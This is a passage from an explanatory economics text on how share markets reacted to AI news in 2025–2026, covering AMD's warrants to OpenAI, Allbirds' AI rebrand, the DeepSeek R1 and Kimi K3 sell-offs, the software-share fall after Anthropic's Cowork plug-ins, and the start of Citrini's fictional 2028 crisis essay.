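AMD's existing shareholders bear the cost. If OpenAI earns the whole warrant, they will own about 91% of the company instead of all of it. Investors who expected that and still paid 23.7% more per share must have thought AMD's whole business had become about 36% more valuable. The expense began to appear in AMD's accounts a year later. Colliander (2026) reported in *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* that AMD recorded a cost of $1.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026 for the warrants it had given OpenAI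 and Meta, and that the two customers could end up owning about a sixth of AMD. In late November, Scott (2026), in the Foreign Policy Journal, valued each customer's full warrant at about $72.6 billion, which implies a share price of about $454.

Demand can be real even when the financing is circular. Carmakers, for example, have long lent money to people who buy their cars. AMD's warrant also has a safeguard, because OpenAI receives nothing unless it buys the processors. In the end, the spending is justified only if people and businesses outside the loop pay enough for AI services to cover the cost of the equipment. The announcement of an order contains little information about whether they will.

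OpenAI has agreed to a five-year contract that Oracle values at $300 billion, several times OpenAI's yearly revenue when the two companies signed. To deliver, Oracle has to buy chips and build data centres, partly with debt. Oracle said in November 2026 that its funding for the contract was in place and included vendor financing, meaning credit from some of its own suppliers. Those suppliers' sales therefore depend on Oracle, and Oracle's income depends on OpenAI. An investor who treats each company's forecast as separate evidence of demand for AI is partly counting the same customer several times.

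### Adding AI to the name

In April 2026 Allbirds, a maker of wool trainers, said it would become an AI company called NewBird AI, and its shares rose about 600% (Chiang Rai Times, *Allbirds Rebrand as "NewBird AI" Send Stock Soaring 600%*, 2026). In June it chose the name Smartbird instead and decided to rent out AI infrastructure. It had doubled its financing to $100 million but had no customers or data centres yet (Constantin, *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot*, 2026). Oracle spends $100 million on capital expenditure about every eight hours. Allbirds also replaced its chief executive (Walk-Morris, *Allbirds officially changes name, appoints new CEO*, 2026).

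No ordinary market news could explain a sevenfold rise in a shoe company's shares, so Allbirds' announcement was almost certainly the cause. But the announcement included more than a new name. Allbirds was changing its business and raising money to do so, and a firm with poor prospects may be worth more after a fresh start. Investors still had very little information, and two months later there were no sales against which to check the price. People also remember this case only because the shares rose so much.

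Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau avoided that problem in their 2001 study of the dot-com boom, *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, by selecting firms that had changed their names, regardless of how their shares performed. Their sample was 95 companies that switched to internet-related names in 1998 and 1999, mostly by adding ".com". Over the ten days around the announcement, the average cumulative abnormal return was about 74%. The gain was similar whether or not the firm did much business on the internet, which is the strongest reason to think that investors were paying for the name. If they had been reacting to real plans, companies with an internet business should have gained more, or at least differently.

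Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau found no sign that the shares fell back afterwards. That would normally be evidence against overreaction, but internet shares were still booming, so investors' enthusiasm had not yet been tested. After the crash, Cooper, Rau and other colleagues studied companies that removed ".com" from their names. Those shares also rose, by about 64% over the sixty days around the announcement. The two groups were different firms, and a new name may signal a new strategy. Even so, it would be strange if adding ".com" and later removing it had both been such good news about future profits.

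Investors in AI shares seem to have been more selective, at least early on. Pietrzak, in *A trillion dollars race*, studied US-listed companies that mentioned ChatGPT in official filings between January and May 2023. Information technology firms consistently gained, but financial and energy companies did not. This suggests that mentioning ChatGPT was not enough by itself to raise a share price, whereas adding ".com" to a company's name apparently was in 1999.

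## DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3: two Chinese models, two different sell-offs

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. A week later Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had the largest one-day loss of market value in any company's history. In July 2026 another Chinese start-up, Moonshot AI, launched the open-weight model Kimi K3, and shares fell again. The S&P 500 lost 1.5% both times, but different companies lost the most, which helps show what investors were reacting to.

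### A week between the release and the fall

News of DeepSeek's work spread in stages:

- 27 December 2024: DeepSeek published a report on V3, the model from which it would build R1, and put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million.
- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek released R1 on a US market holiday.
- 22 January: AI shares surged after President Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure, as The Kathmandu Post's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (2025) recalled.
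- 23 January: *Nature* reported that R1 had thrilled scientists, according to a timeline by Sherwood News.
- 25 January: The Wall Street Journal contrasted DeepSeek's training cost with the $100 million to $1 billion that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US laboratory Anthropic, had given for other models.
- 26 January: DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.
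- 27 January: Nvidia's shares fell 17% to $118.42, a loss of $589 billion according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. Reuters counted $593 billion.

Nvidia's 17% fall was far outside ordinary variation. If the stock had a beta of 2 and a daily standard deviation of 3.5%, the S&P 500's fall would account for 3 of the 17 percentage points, leaving an abnormal return of −14%, or four standard deviations.

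Shares also fell in other companies that would sell less if AI needed less computing. The Kathmandu Post listed falls of 17.4% at the chipmaker Broadcom, 29.9% at Vertiv, which makes data-centre equipment, and 28.3% at Vistra, an electricity company. Meta, which buys chips and builds its own AI products, rose 1.9%. Investors almost certainly sold Broadcom, Vertiv and Vistra because they had changed their minds about how much computing AI would need. CME Group, which runs financial exchanges, noted that investors were also cautious before a Federal Reserve meeting and several large companies' results, but ordinary caution doesn't explain why Vistra fell so far while Meta rose. The yield on ten-year US government bonds also fell, to 4.53%, which would normally help electricity companies.

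Companies that use AI seem to have gained. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, compared US firms whose managers mentioned generative AI on earnings calls in 2023 and 2024 with firms whose managers did not, leaving out AI developers and their hardware suppliers. From 21 to 28 January, the first group's cumulative abnormal return was about 1.2 percentage points higher, and the gap did not reverse over the following month. The developers and suppliers had a cumulative abnormal return of −4.6%. These results are preliminary. The window also covers the first full week of Trump's second presidency, but Zhao found no such gap when sorting firms by how often their managers had mentioned tariffs.

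### What the delay shows

By 27 January, the training cost had been public for a month and R1 for a week. The newsletter Surface Area noted that people on X had discussed almost every angle by the 23rd, yet the market hardly moved that day or the next. If investors price in public facts immediately, the delay needs explaining.

Some of the facts did arrive late. On 20 January R1's abilities were known only from the claims of a little-known company. Outsiders tested the model during the week, and on the Sunday the app ranking showed that ordinary people wanted it. Stargate may also have hidden an earlier reaction by giving investors a reason to buy the shares that R1 made less attractive.

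Still, a weekend of tests and downloads probably did not justify the whole move. Many investors had probably not heard of R1, or had not worked out what it might mean for Nvidia, until others explained it. One of those others was Jeffrey Emanuel, a Brooklyn blogger who published a 12,000-word case for betting against Nvidia. Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*, which summarises a MarketWatch article, dates the post to 24 January, while Axios' *The new AI trade emerging after DeepSeek shock* (2025) dates it to the 25th. The day after he posted it, 35 people had read it. Then the investors Chamath Palihapitiya and Naval Ravikant shared it with their 1.8 million and 2.6 million followers on X.

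Emanuel's essay described several threats to Nvidia, of which DeepSeek was only one. It resembles the combined articles on the Bloomberg terminal, which move prices more than reprints do. The essay's publication date fits the fall in Nvidia's share price much better than R1's release date does. But the Wall Street Journal article and the app ranking came out on the same weekend, and all three would have led investors to sell the same shares, so nobody can say how much of the $589 billion loss was due to the essay.

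The main facts had been available for days before the price fell, so the delay is good evidence that attention affected the price. It doesn't show that the lower price was wrong, because investors may have taken a week to notice an important fact and paid too much for Nvidia until then.

### How the story spread on Bluesky

Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, fitted a model related to Shiller's epidemic model to posts about DeepSeek on the social network Bluesky. They studied 17 communities, six connected with AI and eleven with academic fields, from 1 January to 1 March 2025. They counted a user as infected for 24 hours after any post containing "deepseek" or "deep seek".

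Shiller's version has one way to catch a story, which is from another carrier. Huynh and colleagues added a second, which is to hear of it from outside the network, for instance on television. The chance that user i starts posting in a short time dt is

(β × eᵢ + μ) dt

where eᵢ is the number of accounts that i follows that are currently posting about DeepSeek, β is the strength of contagion along each link, and μ is the outside influence. To separate the two, the researchers looked at users who followed nobody currently posting about DeepSeek. If such a user started to post, the prompt had to come from elsewhere.

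Posts rose slightly after 20 January among AI researchers, computer scientists and engineers, while communities further from the subject stayed quiet until 27 January. This matches the behaviour of share prices and suggests that specialists knew of R1 for a week before most other people paid attention. In ten of the eleven communities with reliable estimates, the number of people posting peaked on 28 January, between 1.3 and 1.6 days after the start of the 27th. Zhao found that US Google searches for DeepSeek peaked the same day. Much of the talk therefore came after share prices fell, and some of it was presumably about the fall.

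Economists on Bluesky seem to have reacted to the headlines more than to one another. The rate at which outside influence led them to start posting was 342 times higher on 27 January than before, but their reproduction number was only 1.03, barely above the level at which talk can grow by itself. Among AI researchers, that rate rose 19-fold, and the reproduction number was 1.37.

None of this can show whether talk moved the market. Huynh and colleagues chose 27 January as the event date partly because the market fell that day. Their model lets outside influence rise only on that date, so it counts any direct reaction to the release on 20 January as contagion. The model's curves fit well, but the researchers restarted them from the real data every day or every few days, so the close fit is weak evidence for the model. Most of the people who sold Nvidia were probably not reacting to posts on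 Bluesky.

### What was true in the story

The popular story was that a Chinese start-up had matched the best American AI for less than $6 million. The actual figure, $5.576 million, was for V3's main training run, which used 2,048 Nvidia chips for about two months, or about 2.8 million chip-hours. That is about $2 per chip-hour, roughly the price of renting a chip. The figure excluded DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments, and buying a computing cluster costs far more than renting one for two months.

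V3's $5.6 million is best compared with the computing cost of other companies' training runs. Taboga cites estimates of $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. By those estimates, V3 was 14 to 34 times cheaper. That is a large saving, but much smaller than the gap between $5.6 million and the billions that US companies were spending on data centres.

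Many researchers doubted the costs that DeepSeek reported. Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, quoted Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, as saying that DeepSeek had secretly obtained 50,000 of Nvidia's better H100 chips. Kahn also wrote, incorrectly, that R1 was small enough to run on a laptop, which made it sound even more threatening to Nvidia. R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up hundreds of gigabytes of memory.

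The prices were easier to check. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable model, o1-preview. DeepSeek might have been selling at a loss, but other companies could download R1, rent chips and sell access to it, and Zhao reports that customers of Microsoft's cloud could use it for about a thirtieth of the price of o1. The 27-fold price gap does not mean that R1 needed 27 times fewer chips, because OpenAI's price included whatever profit margin it had chosen.

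### Would cheaper AI need fewer chips?

Investors sold Nvidia on the theory that if each task needs less computing, the world will buy fewer chips. But people also use more of a thing when it gets cheaper. Suppose the chips needed per task fall to a fraction s of their former level, prices fall in proportion, and a 1% price cut raises use by about e%. Use then grows by a factor of s^(−e), and the total demand for chips changes by a factor of

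s × s^(−e) = s^(1−e)

If the computing per task falls by 90%, s is 0.1. With e = 0.5, use roughly triples and demand for chips falls by 68%. With e = 1.2, use grows nearly 16-fold and demand for chips rises by 58%. Whether demand for chips rises or falls depends on whether e is above or below 1, which nobody knew in January 2025.

The case where e exceeds 1 is called the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that using a resource more efficiently could raise its total consumption. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, invoked it on the day of the fall, and Pat Gelsinger, the former chief executive of Intel, wrote that the markets were "getting it wrong". Both had made their careers in companies that benefit from demand for computing, but Kahn gives reasons to think they may have been right. Cost was one of the main obstacles to companies' use of AI. Models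 such as R1 also give better answers when they use more computing on each question, so customers have a reason to spend some of the savings on more computing. A laboratory that can train a model more cheaply may simply train a better one for the same money.

But more demand for chips does not necessarily mean more profit for Nvidia. Its lead was greatest in chips for training models, and rivals such as AMD were more competitive in chips for running them. Cheap models would shift demand towards chips for running models, so an investor could accept the Jevons argument and still sell some Nvidia shares.

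### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its parameters by the end of the month. K3 ranked third on an index of model ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. This was real news because many observers, including Amodei, had not expected a Chinese laboratory to get so close to the best US models for another six months (Gordon, 2026, *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*).

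However, K3 was not nearly as cheap as R1 had been. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, against $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used about twice as many tokens as a typical model. Running all of Artificial Analysis's tests with K3 cost $2,437. That was 57% less than with Fable 5 and 29% less than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but almost four times as much as with Grok 4.5, a somewhat weaker model from Elon Musk's xAI.

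Taboga set the returns around the two releases side by side:

| | DeepSeek R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | n/a | −17.1% |
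| Zhipu AI | n/a | −35.1% |

He interprets R1 as news about how much computing AI requires, which hurt the companies that sell computing. He sees K3 as news that another credible supplier had entered the market at roughly the existing price, which hurt companies in the same business. Zhipu (also called Z.ai) had offered the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 appeared, and MiniMax was a close competitor. Alibaba and Tencent develop models too, but they also own cloud services, shops or games and have millions of customers, so they can profit from AI even if models become a commodity.

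Zhipu's shares fell even though K3 cost more than Zhipu's GLM-5.2, at about $2.30 per million tokens on a blended measure compared with $0.90, according to The Standard's *Moonshots Kimi K3 debut seen as AIs next DeepSeek Moment*. Goldman Sachs analysts thought investors were worried about unstable prices and about how long any Chinese company could stay in the lead.

Taboga warns against reading the table as a measure of what the releases caused. He did not adjust the returns for wider market movements. Besides the earnings seasons and the US–Iran war, a general fall in chip shares overlapped with K3's window. He also measured from the close on the first day of each window to the close on the last, so DeepSeek's figures cover one trading day and K3's cover two.

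Assuming a beta of 2 again, the market's fall alone would account for roughly 3 of the 4.6 points that Nvidia lost in July 2026. The remaining 1.6 points are well within two days' normal noise, so there is no clear sign that K3 hurt Nvidia. Zhipu's shares are volatile, and had risen by as much as 40% in June, but even with a daily standard deviation of 8%, their 35% fall in two days would be about three standard deviations. Neither a war nor a sell-off in chips would explain why Zhipu lost a third of its value while Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker that also develops AI models, rose 3.9%.

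The wider fall had several other causes, including poorly received results from Netflix and the chipmaker TSMC, the war and fears about interest rates, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese open-source model just triggered another AI selloff*. According to 三立新聞網's *費半跌落熊市的元兇！揭密中國最強AI模型Kimi K3* (2026), the Philadelphia semiconductor index was in a bear market (conventionally, at least 20% below its peak) by 17 July. It lost only 5.8% in the two days after the launch, so it must have been at least 15% below its peak before the launch.

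Taboga's interpretation fits the US companies less well. Alphabet and Meta fell more in July 2026 than in January 2025, although they are the sort of diversified company he expects to be safe. Investors may have feared that customers would switch to Chinese models. In comments reported by 李 in *月之暗面引爆AI交易变局，盘点新格局下的赢家与输家*, Morningstar analyst Malik Ahmed Khan rejected that explanation for the falls in Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, because he did not believe that US companies and government agencies would adopt foreign open-weight models to save money. Some companies already had, including the delivery firm DoorDash, which gives simpler work to Moonshot's models. But a fall of 5% or 6% during an earnings season, when chip shares were already sliding, needs no special explanation.

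### What happened afterwards

Much of the loss from DeepSeek reversed quickly. The Nasdaq 100 recovered within days, according to Sherwood News, though an index often regains 3% by chance. Nvidia took longer. It was worth about $3.5 trillion before the fall and a little over $3 trillion at the end of that Thursday, but it later passed $5 trillion.

Demand for chips kept growing. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, and the big cloud companies kept building data centres. Use of AI grew much faster than Nvidia's sales. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models, weekly use rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 7.49 trillion a year later and 58 trillion in July 2026. The share of the four leading US laboratories fell from 64% to 23%, but use of their models still grew nearly forty-fold.

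Taboga calls this the Jevons paradox in practice. The pattern fits, but a real test would compare chip sales with what they would have been if AI had stayed expensive. Models also became far more capable over those eighteen months, which would have raised demand at any price, and OpenRouter's growth partly reflects its own popularity. The figures do rule out the outcome investors feared, at least over that period.

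The sellers may still have made a reasonable bet. If they thought that Nvidia would be worth half as much if cheap AI cut the demand for chips, a 17% fall would mean that they had raised the chance of this happening by 34 percentage points, to about one in three if they had previously ignored it. That change does look excessive for a week with few new facts, and the investment bank Jefferies called the reaction "largely overdone" at the time, in a note quoted by Fortune (2025). But the later boom in chip sales is only modest evidence that Jefferies was right, because even on the sellers' odds, chip sales would hold up two times out of three.

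After K3, some investors drew the opposite conclusion about chips within one trading day. Shares in SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, rose by as much as 5.4% on Monday 20 July on expectations that competition between model developers would increase spending on infrastructure, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026). K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.4 terabytes of memory even when compressed, so running it takes a lot of hardware. Within days of the launch, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them.

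## January and February 2026: AI product launches and the fall in software shares

The sell-offs after DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 mainly hit companies that build AI or sell the equipment for it. In early 2026, investors instead sold shares in companies whose products AI might replace. The fall began after the release of free add-ons for an existing Anthropic product, and within three weeks it had spread from legal publishers to insurance brokers, trucking firms and cybersecurity companies.

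### Eleven plug-ins and $285 billion

On 12 January 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork, an AI agent that carries out multi-step office tasks with little supervision. By the next day Fortune (2026) was discussing it as a threat to start-ups. On Friday 30 January Anthropic released eleven open-source plug-ins for Cowork. Each bundles instructions, commands and links to outside data for a particular job. The legal plug-in reviews documents, flags risks and tracks compliance, according to Anthropic's *Personalizzare Cowork con i plugin*, which called the feature a "research preview" for paying users.

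Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* (2026) covered the release of the plugins on Friday 30 January. US shares rose on Monday, and the falls began in Europe on Tuesday 3 February. By 12:30 in London, RELX, which owns the legal database LexisNexis, was down 11% (Sharecast News, 2026). Over the day, Thomson Reuters lost 16%, RELX 14% and the Dutch legal publisher Wolters Kluwer 13%, according to Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed*. LegalZoom, which sells legal services online, lost nearly 20%.

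The selling then spread from legal and data companies to most of the software sector and much of financial technology, and finally to the investment firms that lend to software companies, according to a Bloomberg report carried by ArcaMax. A Goldman Sachs basket of US software shares fell 6%, while the Nasdaq 100 fell 1.6%.

The $285 billion figure comes from a Bloomberg article by Easton, Ren and Reinicke, *Anthropic AI tool sparks US$285 bil rout*, which applied it to software, financial services and asset management together. Later articles often describe it as the loss in software or technology alone. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in InvestmentNews' *AI fears slam software stocks as Anthropic, Apple sharpen competition*, counted a loss of nearly $300 billion for a different group, the 138 companies in one software and services fund. The size is therefore about right, but it depends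 on which companies one includes.

The plug-ins almost certainly set off the fall in legal publishers' shares. RELX was heading for its biggest one-day drop since 1988, according to a Reuters report on the website of its subsidiary LexisNexis. The FTSE 100 had reached a record that morning, DIGIT noted, so general bad news was not pushing London shares down. The companies whose businesses were closest to the plug-ins also fell first and furthest.

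The cause of the fall in software shares as a whole is less clear. In *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI’s path* (2026), Ford and Reinicke reported that the companies in a large iShares software fund had lost almost $1 trillion in value over seven days, starting before the plug-ins came out. Microsoft had disappointed investors the week before by reporting only 15 million paying users for Copilot, its AI assistant.

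Anthropic also releases products so often that timing is weak evidence that a launch caused a fall in software shares. *Anthropic’s Secret Weapon Is Its Manic Productivity* (Olson, 2026) reports that the company launched more than 30 products and features in January alone, which is more than one for every trading day. Almost any fall in software shares that month would therefore have come just after a launch.

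### The falls spread to other industries

On Thursday 5 February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which it promoted for financial research among other things. *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* (Nolan, 2026) reported that shares in the financial-data company FactSet fell 10%, and that S&P Global, Moody's and Nasdaq also dropped sharply. OpenAI also released a new coding model that day.

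Reporters also attributed most of the next falls to announcements, though from much smaller companies. Shares in insurance brokers fell on 9 February after Insurify, a comparison site, launched an app inside ChatGPT. Wealth managers' shares fell the next day after the start-up Altruist released an AI tool for tax planning. Property-services shares fell on 11 February without any comparable announcement. Trucking and freight shares fell on 12 February after a press release from Algorhythm Holdings, a tiny company that used to sell karaoke machines.

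The S&P 500 fell 1.6% on 12 February. AppLovin, an advertising-software company, lost 19.7% despite reporting a stronger profit than analysts had expected. Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*, also listed a 12.3% fall in Cisco, but Cisco had warned of lower profit margins. Analysts linked that warning to the rising price of computer memory, so AI was partly to blame, but through a chip shortage rather than a threat to replace Cisco's products. Walmart and McDonald's both rose, so investors were not simply selling everything.

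On 20 February Anthropic introduced Claude Code Security, which looks for weaknesses in software and proposes fixes, and shares in cybersecurity companies fell. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* pointed out that Google and OpenAI already had similar tools. IBM's shares fell next, on 23 February.

The announcements that triggered selling were becoming less informative. A new model from a leading laboratory might change the prospects of a company that sells financial data, but investors could learn very little about the future of freight from a former karaoke company's press release. More likely, they already expected AI to disrupt one industry after another, and sold when any announcement drew their attention to the next.

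### Why agents might shrink software companies

Most large business-software companies rent their products over the internet, a model called software as a service (SaaS), and many charge a fee for each user. Suppose a company pays $100 a month for each of 1,000 customer-service workers to use a program. If AI agents do enough of the work that the company needs only 600 workers, the software vendor loses 40% of its revenue from that customer, even though the customer depends on the program as much as before. The vendor would have to raise the fee to $167 to make up the loss.

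AI could also make it harder to raise the fee. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code make it cheaper for customers to write their own software, so they can refuse a price rise or demand a discount. Agents may also make customers more willing to change vendors. Companies stay with a vendor partly because office workers dislike learning a new program, but an agent can switch programs easily.

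Some customers had already left their software vendors. Lee Robinson of the software company Cursor wrote in December 2025 that it had replaced a system it rented for managing its website with one it built itself, saving tens of thousands of dollars in fees. The vendor, Sanity, replied that its product also helped people work together, which Cursor's version could not easily do. Cursor makes AI coding tools, so it is not a typical customer.

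Investors could have sold software shares because they expected slower growth, even if they thought the companies would survive. If a share has a discount rate of 8%, cutting its growth forecast from 5% to 4% lowers its price by 25%, which is how much the S&P Software & Services Index lost between 12 January and 23 February.

### Why customers might stay

Running, repairing and updating a program makes up 60 to 80% of its lifetime cost, by a common rule of thumb cited in Klotz (2026), *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*. If development makes up 30% of the cost and AI cuts that part by 90%, the total falls by only 27%. A vendor can spread these costs over thousands of customers, while a company that builds its own software pays them alone. Vendors can use coding agents too. Klotz concluded that companies would mostly keep buying regulated and critical systems, and that building made most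 sense for simple utilities and for programs that set a company apart from its competitors.

This argument depends on AI being much better at writing software than at maintaining it, and agents may well learn to do both.

Switching software is also slow and risky. In *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS* (Kahn, 2026), the historian James Cortada said that companies had taken four decades to move from the programming language COBOL to more modern ones. A payroll mistake costs far more than a software subscription, and Cortada compared using AI to write a payroll system to changing a tyre on a moving car.

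Somebody also has to be liable for mistakes. Anthropic told users of the legal plug-in to have licensed lawyers review its analysis before relying on it. The plug-in can therefore save lawyers time, but they remain responsible for the work, as do accountants and doctors who use AI. This protects lawyers better than it protects Thomson Reuters, because a lawyer could check the plug-in's work without paying for a rival product.

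Legal publishers are better protected because of their data. Thomson Reuters owns a large legal database, which an AI model cannot reproduce by writing code. According to Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*, Anthropic's plug-in mainly threatened the company's tools for automating lawyers' work. But the company was relying on those tools for much of its growth, so the threat could still lower its share price substantially.

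A similar defence applies to Salesforce, which makes software that companies use to keep customer records. An AI agent needs those records to contact a customer. About 80% of the largest US companies keep such data with Salesforce, according to *市場憂慮 AI 代理人衝擊軟體業 Salesforce 股價挫跌或遭低估 16%* (林, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also argued that agents would use existing software instead of replacing it. On 24 February Anthropic announced plug-ins that work with products from Salesforce, Intuit, FactSet and others, which fits his view, and software shares rose.

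These are good reasons to expect most customers to stay, but customers can stay and still pay less. An investor could therefore accept every argument in this section about why customers need software companies and still sell the shares. Oliver Hart, a Nobel Prize-winning economist whom Kahn also interviewed, suggested that companies might experiment with building software just to get better terms from vendors. Kahn also gives commercial printing as an example of a wrong prediction of doom. Desktop publishing did not kill commercial printers in the 1990s, and the number of print shops rose to a record, but competition squeezed their profits until the industry consolidated.

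### Was there anything new in the plug-ins?

Anthropic had described the plug-ins as a fairly minor update. Cowork had already been public for eighteen days, and the plug-ins, which are sets of files that any user can edit, did not make the underlying model more capable. The most important new fact was that Anthropic itself was moving into legal work, which might reasonably worry Thomson Reuters. The release had a much less obvious connection to PayPal and the travel company Expedia, whose shares each fell more than 10% that day.

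The fall looks too large even for Thomson Reuters. Its legal business brings in about half its revenue. If that business also made up half the company's value and accounted for the whole 16% loss, investors marked it down by about a third because of a free preview that few lawyers had tried.

Investors had also believed for months that AI could hurt these companies. Thomson Reuters shares had lost about 22% in 2025, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Legal AI Tool Debut Hits European Data Company Shares*, and RELX shares had fallen by almost half from their peak a year earlier. Ford and Reinicke called the launch "innocuous on its face" but thought that investors took it seriously because Anthropic's tools had already changed programming. They quoted KeyBanc analyst Jackson Ader, who wrote that legal work might be followed by "sales or marketing or finance", and the same release already contained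 plug-ins for all three.

The delay supports the same conclusion. The announcement was public for the whole of Monday's trading, yet US shares rose that day. As with DeepSeek, prices moved when investors paid attention to facts that were already public.

So the plug-ins mostly prompted investors to act on an old belief, which could still be true. Michael O'Rourke, a strategist at Jonestrading, denied that the fall was an overreaction. He said that after two years of talk about AI changing the world, investors had begun to see it happen. A concrete example can reasonably make a vague risk seem more likely. But the risk had been visible in programming for a year, and a legal plug-in seems unlikely to have added enough evidence to justify a loss of $285 billion in a day. Momentum probably caused part of the fall, and Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson said that the selling had begun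 to feed on itself.

### What happened to software companies later in 2026

The shares kept falling until April, when the S&P Software & Services Index was more than 26% below its late-January level, and then recovered. On 6 October the index reached its highest level since November 2025 (Sunil, 2026, *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade*). Reversing a 26% fall takes a 35% gain. One software fund rose 41% between April and mid-October (Ehsan, 2026, *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April*).

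Company results were better than the sellers had feared. Analysts raised their forecast of the sector's 2026 profit growth from 13.8% at the end of March to 20.6% in October. In late August Salesforce's shares rose 22% in a week after good results, and its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said that customers were leaving at close to the lowest rate ever, according to White.

Still, the better forecasts explain only a small part of the recovery. Raising the growth forecast from 13.8% to 20.6% makes expected 2026 profits about 6% higher, but the recovery required a rise of about 35% in the index. Most of the rebound must have come from investors becoming more optimistic about profits in the distant future, or more willing to bear risk, after moving the other way only months before.

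Figures on what companies buy are less reassuring than the share prices. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, collected several of them:

- Purchased packaged software rose from 46.3% of US private software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that companies wrote for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%.
- In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, 32% said that their organisation had skipped a software purchase, whether of a whole product or a single feature, because coding agents let it make its own version.
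- Among 13,338 developers who build software for their own organisations, only 18.6% said they were replacing paid vendors.
- US software publishers employed 652,900 people in August 2026, 1.7% fewer than at the peak in November 2022.

The investment figures stop before the sell-off, so they can't show whether it was justified. They also value in-house software by developers' pay, so they wouldn't capture a team using AI to build twice as much for the same pay. The McKinsey result is the best evidence for the bears, but it counts forgoing one small feature the same as dropping Salesforce, so it doesn't show how much money was involved. Employment is also a weak test, because software companies can lay off programmers when AI helps them write code and still be doing well. Together, the figures show some customers building software instead of buying it, but no general move away from paid software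 by the autumn of 2026.

Not every company recovered with the index. Shares in the cybersecurity companies CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks had all more than doubled by October, as customers spent more to protect themselves against attacks that use AI. Investors who sold cybersecurity shares after the launch of Claude Code Security appear to have got even the direction wrong. Companies that charge per user did much worse. ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office tasks, fell 19% in late October after reporting slower contract growth (Moadel, 2026, *ServiceNow Tumbles 19% as Slower Contract Growth Overshadows Raised AI Target*). By 22 November it was down almost 43% for the year (AktienCheck, 2026, *Salesforce Aktie*).

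ServiceNow's October fall followed new information about its own business, unlike the February fall. Salesforce's 9.45% fall on 17 November is harder to explain. Commentators again blamed AI agents, but Silverman's *Salesforce Suffers Stock Slide Amid Layoffs Report, Cyberattack* reported two other possible causes, a report of layoffs and a cyberattack. Technology shares in general were also falling that month.

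Investors who sold software shares in February may still turn out to be right. In early October 2026 a group of developers used coding agents to write twelve open-source programs modelled on products such as Photoshop and Excel, producing 2.6 million lines of code in twelve days. The group estimated that the typical program was only 50% ready for real work. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management expects the real test for software companies to come in the second half of 2027, when new data centres could make AI coding a bigger threat.

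## February 2026: the Citrini essay about a crisis in 2028

On Sunday 22 February 2026, nearly three weeks into the fall in software shares, a small firm called Citrini Research published *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (2026), a fictional memo dated 30 June 2028. Its imaginary analyst looks back on two years in which AI worked so well that it wrecked the economy. The preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". Alap Shah, of the firm LOTUS, contributed the idea. James van Geelen founded Citrini in 2023, and its newsletter became the top finance publication on Substack after it identified AI and weight-loss drugs early as good investments, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*.

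Citrini invented the events in the essay, so it contained no new facts about any company. Any share price moves it caused were reactions to the story itself.

### From office jobs to mortgages

The imaginary crisis develops in five steps.

1. *Software companies lose their pricing power.* By mid-2026 customers can build passable copies of the software they rent, so they demand discounts. One buyer gets 30% off after mentioning talks with OpenAI. Vendors that charge per user also lose revenue whenever their customers lay off staff.
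2. *Middlemen lose their customers.* AI agents shop on people's behalf and never tire of comparing prices. Dozens of cheap rivals undercut the food-delivery company DoorDash. Agents also avoid the 2–3% fee on card payments by paying in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the dollar, which hurts Mastercard and American Express.
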